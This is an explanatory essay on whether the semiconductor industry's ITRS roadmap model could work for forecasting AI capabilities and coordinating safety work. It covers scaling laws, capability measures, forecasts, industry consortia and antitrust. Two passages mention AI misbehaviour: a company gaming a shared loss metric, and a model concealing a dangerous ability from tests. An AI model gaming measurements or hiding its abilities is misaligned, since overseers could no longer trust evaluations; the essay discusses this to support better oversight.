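# How well the semiconductor industry's roadmap model (ITRS) transfers to AI capability and safety

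## How the semiconductor roadmap worked, and what AI has tried so far

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a shared plan for making better computer chips. Experts from the world's chipmakers, their suppliers, universities and government laboratories wrote it together and revised it from 1998 until the last edition in 2016. Each edition covered roughly the next fifteen years and consisted largely of tables of the properties that a chip or factory process would need, with a number for each property in each year. Competing companies worked on the same committees to set these numbers.

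AI developers have nothing comparable to the semiconductor roadmap. People who worry about AI safety have some reason to want one, since a dated, public account of which capabilities are coming, and which safeguards have to be ready by then, would let researchers and governments prepare. Whether the chip industry's model could produce such an account for AI depends on how the model worked and the conditions it relied on.

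### From Moore's law to the ITRS

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, wrote that the number of components on the cheapest-to-make chip was doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years (reprinted in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, 2004). Moore's law now usually means a doubling about every two years. Allan's *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap* describes this pace as an expectation that the industry has set for its customers.

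The roadmap began as a government exercise. In April 1991 a presidential advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to a workshop in North Carolina to consider whether American firms could have a manufacturing process with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, about one generation earlier than forecast. The workshop led to a report, *Micro Tech 2000*. Spencer and Seidel (2004) recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* that people in the industry responded to the report by generally agreeing that the acceleration was possible but wondering whether it would pay.

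The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to carry on the work, with Moore in the chair. About 200 people met in Texas in November 1992, and the resulting document, the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), set out needs for five successive generations of chips, up to 2007. *Micro Tech 2000* had aimed at one generation in one year. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, the US delegate to the later international committee, called the first NTRS a "pretty rushed job" by the standards that followed. New editions came out in 1994 and 1997. In April 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the NTRS became the ITRS.

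By the end of the ITRS, its goals had spread well beyond silicon transistors, according to *What is the IRDS?* by the IEEE, the international engineering society. In May 2016 the IEEE started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which keeps the fifteen-year horizon. The IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* treats AI mainly as a reason to build particular chips and packages, though one white paper discusses AI in robots and other autonomous machines.

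### One turn of the cycle

The ITRS came out in a complete new edition in odd years, with corrected tables in even years. The corrections could be extensive. In the 2004 update, the groups changed 128 of 218 tables, according to the trade magazine Solid State Technology.

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) lists 936 volunteers who worked on the roadmap, including 549 from chipmakers, 181 from suppliers of equipment and materials, and 183 from universities, institutes and research consortia. They were divided into working groups by subject, such as lithography (printing the circuit pattern on the wafer), interconnect (the wiring), packaging and testing. A few groups, such as the one for measurement and the one for environment, safety and health, worked across all the other subjects. Each region had its own groups, which met quarterly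 and sent one or two members to the international group on the same subject. A committee with two to four members per region oversaw the groups. Suppliers made up a larger share of groups working on near-term needs (58% of the interconnect group) than of those working on distant ones (8% of the group on experimental devices).

The committee began with a small set of master tables, and the most important row in them was the technology node. A node is one generation of chip manufacturing. The ITRS named it after the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next. Each full node multiplied that length by about 0.7. This reduced the area of a component to 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.49, of its previous size, so about twice as many fit in the same space. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) shows the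 half-pitch falling from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 90 in 2004, 65 in 2007, 45 in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016. Each date marked the year in which a first company would reach volume production and a second would follow within three months. The dates therefore describe the leading manufacturers, while most factories at any given time ran older processes.

The working groups then derived their own tables from the master rows, picking one master row as the "driver" of each requirement. Rows reproduced in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) show how mechanical this could be. The length of a microprocessor's gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, was to shrink from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 25 in 2007. The error that lithography could add to that length was to shrink from 5.3 nanometres to 2.0, staying at about 8% of the gate length every year. If the committee moved a driver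 row forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default, and the specialists argued from that starting point. The committee also wanted the master tables to counter the specialists' caution, because the editors thought that working groups, left alone, tended to ask for too little.

Finally, the roadmap coloured the cells in its tables to show whether a manufacturing solution existed. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one they could manufacture, and red meant that nobody knew of one with reasonable confidence. People in the industry called a run of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 2003 edition added a category for interim work-arounds that would let production start on time.

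### A row from the 2001 tables

A thin insulating film, the gate oxide, lies under the gate. When the gate gets shorter, the film has to get thinner, or the transistor loses much of the benefit of shrinking. In the table below, the film thickness figures come from Semiconductor Digest, and the two rows above them come from the 2001 summary.

| Year of production | 2002 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
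| Memory half-pitch (nm) | 115 | 80 | 65 |
| Microprocessor gate length (nm) | 53 | 32 | 25 |
| Equivalent oxide thickness (nm) | 1.2–1.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Colour of the thickness cell | not yet red | red | red |

The red has a physical cause. Electrons tunnel through a film this thin, so current leaks even when the transistor is off. Doering described an Intel laboratory device with 0.8 nanometres of oxide, which is fewer than three layers of atoms, and a film like that has lost most of its ability to insulate. The word "equivalent" points to the way out. A material with a higher dielectric constant (written κ, and about 3.9 for silicon dioxide) gives the gate the same electrical grip from a thicker layer:

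equivalent thickness = physical thickness × 3.9 / κ

A film 5 nanometres thick with a κ of 20 has about the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, but far fewer electrons leak through it. In 2001 nobody knew whether any such material would be as reliable as silicon dioxide. The working group could therefore calculate what it needed, and by when, without knowing how to make it.

For a firm that built machines for depositing such films, a red cell for 2005 in this row meant that it needed a finished machine in 2003 or 2004, and that its customers had publicly agreed that they would need one. Allan explains that chipmakers expect a production tool 12 to 24 months before production begins, and prototypes earlier still. A university group could read the same cell as an open research problem with a target value and a date, which it could cite in a grant application. The US government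 used the early roadmaps to help set its research priorities, and SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' research consortium, organised its programmes along the same lines. After the 1992 edition concluded that the industry was spending too little on design, testing and packaging relative to factory processes, SEMATECH's board ordered new work on them the following year. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the whole roadmapping exercise at about $1 million a year, which seems very low given its influence.

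### Forecasting, setting targets, dividing up work

The tables served three purposes, and much of the confusion about roadmaps comes from failing to distinguish them. The editors did not classify the purposes this way, but all three appear in their text.

The ITRS gave the industry's "best current estimate" of when a technology would arrive. A notice on its title page limited the document to "technology assessment only", without regard to commercial considerations about particular products or equipment. Companies made no commitments by taking part, and the committee declined to endorse any of the possible solutions it listed.

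The targets were what engineers would have to develop for the industry to stay on Moore's law, so they could be right even if the industry then failed to stay on it. The editors warned that red numbers marked where progress might stop and were not targets. They also warned that it would be a "serious mistake" to treat every number in the tables as sure to happen, though people evidently did.

Setting targets also conflicts with forecasting accurately. In *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, Andrew Kahng, who chaired the ITRS design group, treats the roadmap as a set of messages from chipmakers to suppliers. He writes that these messages need some overshoot, so an industry that needs a capability in a given year asks for it a year early to be safe. He adds that a document that competitors write together can only be so accurate. Both points are reasons for caution in using a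 roadmap as evidence about the future.

Dividing up the work was the roadmap's least visible job and possibly its most useful. The 1992 groups split the cost of processing a wafer among the steps, with 35% for lithography and 25% for metal layers and etching, so each specialty knew its budget. Beyond that, the division was voluntary. The ITRS listed needs for everyone, and consortia and local decision-makers then chose which ones to fund (Bennett 2007, *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?*). Nobody was assigned a red cell, but the common list made it easier to see which red cells nobody had taken on.

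### What AI researchers have called a roadmap

In 2015 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, remarked that no detailed roadmap for AI existed. Several groups have since used the word "roadmap" for rather different things.

GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general-purpose AI, proposed an AI Roadmap Institute in 2016. The institute's staff would collect different groups' research plans, translate them into common terms and compare them. This could help researchers divide up work, because they could see where their plans overlapped and what they left out. Unlike the semiconductor roadmap, the proposal set no industry-wide dates or numerical requirements.

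Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the most substantial effort, a 20-year community roadmap for AI research in the United States, which the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2019. Its contributors organised the field under broad themes, such as machines that combine many abilities and machines that interact well with people, and asked the government for national research centres and shared infrastructure. The roadmap set targets, though in prose, and sketched a division of labour. It was also a case for public money, and in this it partly resembled the chip model. Doering recalled that the first NTRS was partly a reply to a government request for the industry's most urgent research needs.

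The closest thing to a successor is probably the 2025 report of AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research. It describes the state of seventeen topics, from reasoning to AI safety, and the open problems in each. It is a research agenda that only loosely divides up the work.

None of these documents has a table like the ones that made the ITRS usable by toolmakers, which listed each measurable requirement, the year it had to be met, and a judgement on whether anyone knew how to meet it. Comparing formats doesn't show whether AI researchers have neglected to draw up such a table or would be unable to fill it in.

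### The conditions behind it

Accounts of the ITRS tend to credit the same few circumstances for its success. Engineers understood the physics of shrinking a transistor well enough to work out requirements years ahead, as with the gate oxide. One measure, feature size, tracked most of what customers cared about, because smaller components were also cheaper and usually faster. Rivals were willing to share precompetitive research, which helps them all without giving any one company's products an advantage. They also bought from the same suppliers, who would not invest until all their customers told them roughly the same thing.

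It is hard to tell from a single success how much each condition matters, but the compound semiconductor industry offers a useful second case. In *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, Bennett (2000), of the US standards institute NIST, asked whether makers of these semiconductors, which use materials such as gallium arsenide instead of plain silicon, could copy the ITRS. He stresses the cultural change behind the original roadmap. Before the mid-1980s, most silicon firms assumed that over half of what they knew was proprietary, but they later found that over half of it could be shared. He also reports the sceptics' view that compound semiconductors had no equivalent of Moore's law and that no shock to market shares had yet pushed rival firms to cooperate. Bennett disagreed on the first point, citing a slow trend in analogue-to-digital converters, which had been gaining one to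 two bits of resolution about every eight years.

Three years later, the ITRS did include compound semiconductors, in a new section on wireless chips. The section had to track noise, output power, efficiency and linearity as well as size. These requirements often conflicted, and the section conceded that roadmaps for such technologies were "not straightforward" to develop.

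## What made chip progress forecastable, and whether AI progress is

The 2001 roadmap could include figures for 2016 because shrinking a transistor followed rules that engineers had written down in the 1970s. AI researchers also have a formula, which relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, but they can work out much less from it. The chip rules themselves were less dependable than people tend to remember.

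### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to make a transistor smaller without impairing its operation. Most of the physics was already known. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a dissertation on the chip industry's research institutions, explains that the IBM group turned this physics into a general method and showed by experiment that it worked.

Engineers choose a factor k greater than 1, divide the transistor's length, width, oxide thickness and voltage by k, and multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it doesn't change, and the small transistor behaves like the large one. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by thickness, so it falls by a factor of k, and so does current. Switching delay is roughly capacitance × voltage ÷ current, so it scales as (1/k × 1/k)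 ÷ (1/k), or 1/k. Power is voltage × current, so it falls by a factor of k². The transistor's area falls by the same factor, so power per unit area stays constant.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

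A k of 1.4 corresponds to one full technology node, so each generation's transistors switched about 40% faster without the chip giving off more heat per unit area.

These factors compound, which is why the tables could extend so far into the future. Suppose a factory makes 250-nanometre features with a 2.5-volt supply and 5 nanometres of gate oxide. Three nodes later, each of these figures is divided by k³, or about 2.7, so the features measure about 91 nanometres and the process needs about 0.9 volts and 1.8 nanometres of oxide. An engineer can calculate these numbers without building the device, and can also see, years in advance, roughly when the oxide will become too thin to insulate well.

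Dennard's group listed where the rules would fail, including the thickness of the oxide and the resistance of the wiring. The most persistent problem was voltage. At room temperature, cutting the current through a switched-off transistor tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. So if engineers reduce the voltage at which a transistor turns on, it leaks more current when it is off. Chipmakers had already been lowering voltage more slowly than the rules required, because higher voltage made chips faster. If voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink by a factor of k and clock frequency rises by the same factor, each transistor uses as much power as before in an area smaller by k². Heat per unit area then nearly doubles with every node.

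### How the forecasts turned out

Khan compared five editions of the roadmap, from 1992 to 2001, with data on real processors. Gate length shrank faster than every edition had projected, but clock frequency (the number of cycles a processor runs each second) and chip size levelled off much earlier than projected. The 2003 edition still projected that clock frequency would rise almost 18-fold, from 2.98 gigahertz to 53.2 gigahertz in 2018. In mid-2004 Intel cancelled its next single-core desktop processors and turned to chips with several cores, which speed up only the work that programmers can divide among the cores.

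Between the 2001 and 2013 editions, the committee cut its forecast growth in maximum clock frequency from 41% a year to 4%. Over ten years, the first rate gives about a 31-fold increase (1.41¹⁰) and the second about a 1.5-fold increase (1.04¹⁰), so a software company that had planned around the first would have overestimated the increase by a factor of about 20.

This qualifies the claim that the ITRS rested on well-understood physics. The editors discussed leakage in the 2001 edition, but they didn't add the heat a processor can give off to their list of limits on clock frequency until 2007, when chipmakers had already settled at around 120 watts. They understood device physics well enough to forecast transistors, but a computer's speed also depended on how much cooling buyers would pay for, which device physics didn't cover.

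The editors had warned that the roadmap's figures were targets. That is a fair defense of the editors, but it doesn't help anyone who needed a forecast, and a target that leaves out the binding constraint isn't much of a guide for engineers either. It also makes the gate-length record somewhat weaker evidence of good forecasting, since companies may have beaten those dates partly because the roadmap had set them. By 2013 the editors observed that they had repeatedly had to reduce projections more than five years out.

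The roadmap was least useful where progress needed an invention. In 2001 the ITRS added a chapter on devices that might replace the silicon transistor, because its editors expected the existing kind to stop shrinking by 2016. Over the next twelve years the chapter listed more than 20 candidates for logic chips, with some added and others dropped in each edition. In 2005 six American chipmakers founded the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to demonstrate a replacement by about 2020. Khan reports that nobody had found one by the end of 2017, although engineers had kept improving silicon chips with new materials and transistor shapes. The initiative's budget averaged about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's. Low funding may explain some of the failure but not all of it, because IBM had worked on superconducting circuits from 1967 to 1983 and given up, partly because silicon kept improving.

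### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

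A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained. A common form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If α is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, ten times as many parameters halve the second term, and the next tenfold increase removes half as much loss as the first.

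This is useful for planning a training run. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Dennard's factors follow from keeping an electric field constant, but nobody has derived the constants A and α from anything so basic. They describe one way of training on one kind of data, and a better training method changes them.

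Predicting abilities from loss is harder still. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in less than 1% of its attempts. At 99% it will succeed in 37% of them, and at 99.9% in 90%. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly, and a forecaster would have to know the error rate on each step to predict when that will happen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

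Developers also improve models after pretraining, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss figures also differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, yet scores on one set of difficult science questions rose from 36% with GPT-4 to 85% with GPT-5. A perfect forecast of the loss would have missed most of this improvement. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was an invention, and forecasters could not have used the loss curve to predict when it would arrive, just as they could not have used the ITRS to predict when a successor to silicon would arrive.

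The loss trend later changed too. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast as a forecaster extending the first line would have predicted. The formula would not have predicted the acceleration either, since it implies that loss falls more and more slowly when computing power grows steadily.

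The faster rate has several possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the old rate may return once the backlog runs out. If instead researchers, or AI systems working for them, have become better at finding training methods, the fast rate could last or increase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. gw's account fits the timing and needs the fewest new assumptions, but it relies on outside guesses about OpenAI's training schedule, and 13 data points are too few to show which explanation is right.

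### Looking for AI's equivalent of feature size

The ITRS built its tables around a length in nanometres, which anyone with the right microscope could check. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a measure that AI developers could share. Companies' current loss figures aren't comparable because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside party could fix much of this with a common test set. They worry more about gaming. For example, a company could train a highly capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite despite its capability. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Nobody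 knows E, the lowest loss any model could reach, so a given loss doesn't show how much improvement is left.

METR's time horizon is easier to grasp. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5. *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's figure for GPT-5.2 in February 2026 as 394 minutes (about six and a half hours).

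Extrapolating from time horizons is risky because small changes in the trend greatly change the forecast. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports about 3.5 months for more recent models. Over two years, the first rate gives an 11-fold increase and the second about 116-fold. The 2001 and 2013 forecasts of clock frequency would take almost eight years to diverge by the same factor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what task length would mean that AI could replace a software team, or whether any finite length would.

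A third option is to combine many benchmarks into an index, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. The units come from a statistical model and have no meaning outside it. The scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months apart, differ by about 1.2 points, but their uncertainty ranges overlap by about 3.5 points. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic's own index has disagreed with Epoch's about recent progress, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

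| Measure | Recent value | Main weakness as a shared measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's falling 0.156 a year since February 2026 | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Time horizon | 394 minutes, GPT-5.2, February 2026 | Covers mainly software; forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 158.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | No natural unit; depends on the benchmarks in it |

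The last two values predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2, so they are already out of date.

Chipmakers also had trouble with their measure of progress. By 2013 the name of a node no longer matched the length of a transistor's channel or any half-pitch on the chip. Engineers could ignore the name, though, because the 2013 tables also listed the actual half-pitches in nanometres. AI benchmarks have a worse problem, called saturation. Once the best models answer nearly every question, the score has little room to rise and no longer separates them. No physical quantity underlies the score, so researchers have to write a harder test and work out how its scores relate to the old ones.

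High benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's research *Notes* for March 2026 report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The semiconductor industry could at least reliably tell whether transistors had shrunk, even when computers stopped getting faster.

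### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The ITRS made forecasts fifteen years ahead, though its clock frequency forecasts were inaccurate even five years out. In 2026, AI forecasters struggled to predict progress over much shorter periods. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes a quantitative model of AI progress, is a good example because it revises its forecasts publicly.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. By April, however, they thought their forecasts had been too slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its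 human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts barely changed in August but jumped again in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

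The main reason for the November change was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

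It is hard to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. Researchers' own estimates of the gain range from about two to four times, though the people who collected them advise caution. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI research assistants explain the acceleration at all. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the forecasters may have to move their dates back again.

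The difference between the two explanations affects more than the forecast dates. Chipmakers used computers to design better chips, but people still did the research that set the pace, so the ITRS committee could treat the rate of progress as roughly given. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, and a small error in estimating that dependence grows with every year of the forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the crucial unknown is whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress when computing power is held fixed. Neither scaling laws nor time horizons show whether it is.

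Toolmakers following the ITRS had to deliver a year or two before production, and they could plan around a date that moved by a few months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. By November he thought it likely in 2027. A team that began an 18-month project in August to have a safeguard ready by 2029 would have lost about a year of lead time by November.

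## Why rival chipmakers could plan together, and whether AI developers can

A toolmaker could plan around the ITRS because its customers, though competitors, had agreed on what they needed. American chipmakers learned to agree on their needs through SEMATECH, their research consortium, and only after failing to agree on a more ambitious plan.

### How SEMATECH settled on toolmakers

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had captured over 80% of the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and all but one American maker had left it. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the decline threatened national security. Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH that year. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, puts its budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department.

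The members then disagreed about how to spend the money. Khan reports that smaller firms wanted to develop manufacturing processes together, larger ones wanted to strengthen their equipment suppliers, and those with big military contracts wanted flexible production of specialised chips. The larger firms presumably would have learned less from a shared process and disclosed more to their rivals.

SEMATECH eventually dropped the idea of developing processes jointly and concentrated on toolmakers. Its members suspected Japanese toolmakers of withholding new machines from American customers for a whole generation, so a better American machine would help all of them. The members in effect pooled their needs as customers, while each kept private its own recipe of materials, settings and steps for running the machines. The roadmap later did the same for the whole industry. A toolmaker could learn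 from its tables how thin a film had to be, but not how any particular chipmaker planned to make it.

Japan's consortium had produced a similar result. It spent $288 million on joint laboratories between 1976 and 1980, and its members never stopped distrusting one another. According to Khan, the main benefit was that Japanese toolmakers improved, and dependence on foreign equipment fell from 75% in 1977 to 50% in 1980. Two consortia in competing countries are a small sample, but they make it less likely that SEMATECH's experience was a fluke.

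Better equipment helped cut the Japanese lead in yield (the share of chips that work) from 50% in 1985 to 9% in 1991, and by 1993 American firms had overtaken Japanese ones in market share. Khan gives SEMATECH only part of the credit. American firms had also moved from DRAM into more profitable chips, trade policy had changed, Japan was in recession, and Korean and Taiwanese competitors were taking sales from Japanese firms.

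Agreeing on what the industry needed didn't oblige chipmakers to buy the equipment developed to meet those needs. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* describes how SEMATECH and the Defense Department paid to improve lithography machines from two American companies, but leading SEMATECH members kept buying from Nikon and Canon. Their special relationships with the Japanese suppliers got them new machines early, and the highest profits on a chip come just after an advance in lithography. Although these members would help fund a shared supplier, they wouldn't give up that early access. The Dutch company ASML bought what remained of the American business in 2001.

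### What the law protected

Cooperation among competitors is legally risky in the United States, where the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by citing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage suffered.

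Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and broadened it in 1993. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, even for conduct they might otherwise condemn per se. Partners who notify the antitrust agencies are liable for actual rather than triple damages, and they may recover their legal fees if they win.

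Flamm calls this "limited antitrust immunity", which slightly overstates the protection, since a venture can still lose in court. The law also gives partners no protection for exchanging prices, costs or sales figures that the research doesn't require, restricting how a member markets its products, or dividing up customers. The ITRS avoided all of these activities, because it listed technical requirements, disclaimed commercial considerations and bound nobody. It also helped that a plan to deliver cheaper chips sooner doesn't look much like a cartel.

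### Why the chipmakers stopped

When the first roadmaps were written, the industry had many leading manufacturers and even more suppliers, but rising costs reduced their numbers. Khan cites figures showing that the number of companies with their own leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, and equipment suppliers merged too. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung each bought a stake in ASML to concentrate work on a new kind of lithography using extreme ultraviolet light. Three large buyers can settle a schedule with one supplier by contract, so a public roadmap table adds little.

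Design had meanwhile separated from manufacturing. Two-thirds of the American chip companies founded between 1978 and 1987 owned no factory, and foundries such as TSMC grew by making other companies' designs. Paolo Gargini, one of the roadmap's main architects, describes the result as a change from "bottom up" to "top down". Chipmakers had once released faster standard processors and memories and left computer makers to find uses for them. Now companies that designed whole products increasingly set the requirements for chips, and the IRDS, the ITRS's successor, was meant to cover their needs.

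Shared research shrank along with the number of firms willing to pay for it. Intel and Samsung pulled out of SEMATECH's main remaining project, and by 2017 SEMATECH no longer existed as a separate organisation. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) says the industry's ability to cooperate "has atrophied" but credits Imec, a Belgian research centre, with still bringing toolmakers and chipmakers together.

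This history complicates any attempt to copy the ITRS. A smaller group of companies should find it easier to agree, but it also has less need to agree in public. The AI industry has only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so it looks more like the chip industry in 2015 than in 1992.

### What AI developers buy in common

Frontier developers share suppliers. Felstead notes that TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips and that ASML has almost complete control of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make them. Many developers also buy processors from Nvidia, and all of them need memory chips and a lot of electricity.

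The chip industry's roadmap model would transfer fairly easily to this hardware. Engineers can state the needs in watts, bytes per second and dollars. Factories and power stations take years to build, so suppliers would benefit from a forecast with dates. A developer could say how much power it expects to need in 2029 without describing how it trains a model, although rivals would learn something about the scale of its plans.

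The case for a hardware roadmap is weaker, however, because supply is concentrated in a few companies. Developers compete for a limited supply of chips, much as chipmakers competed for early lithography machines, and each may prefer a private contract to an honest entry in a public table. A roadmap would also help safety only a little, because governments could use it to estimate how much computing power was coming but not which abilities developers would get from it.

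Outside evaluation is a more promising subject for planning. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and training as well as its finished models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

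If several developers rely on the same evaluators, those evaluators resemble SEMATECH's toolmakers. Developers could publish a list of the tests they expect to need, with dates, and mark in red those that nobody knows how to build. One entry might be a reliable way to detect that a model is concealing a dangerous ability. This is an extrapolation from the chip model, and its obvious flaw is that a toolmaker does well by pleasing its customers, while an evaluator must be free to report that a customer's model is unsafe. Developers could help set the list, but they probably shouldn't be the only ones paying for the work.

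### What they keep secret

A roadmap for AI models would have to draw on developers' training methods, data and unreleased models, which they guard most closely. Even when OpenAI published its loss record, outsiders had to guess the training schedule behind it.

Chipmakers had secrets too, and often couldn't keep them for long. IBM spent decades researching copper wiring for chips, and within a few years of its success other firms had copper in production, including some that had done no basic research on it. But those firms still needed factories and machines to use what they had learned. An AI developer that already has enough computing power could probably use a rival's training method soon after hearing of it, so AI developers have more to lose by sharing than chipmakers did.

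Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information. The ITRS listed what chipmakers would need, whereas a test of an unreleased model shows what its developer has already achieved. Felstead points out that access to such models could let a competitor infer market-sensitive facts. Even so, developers may be withholding more than they need to, as Bennett says silicon firms once did.

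### The dispute over antitrust

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) mainly argues that fear of antitrust action deters developers from working together on safety. Felstead concedes that courts would probably uphold most such work, and he thinks the research law may already cover joint test protocols and shared benchmarks, but he believes the uncertainty is enough to put companies off. He considers the hard case to be a coordinated pause, which a court could treat as an agreement to limit output.

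His 2025 paper examines four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each version, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop similar work.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
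| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable; a court could find it illegal per se |
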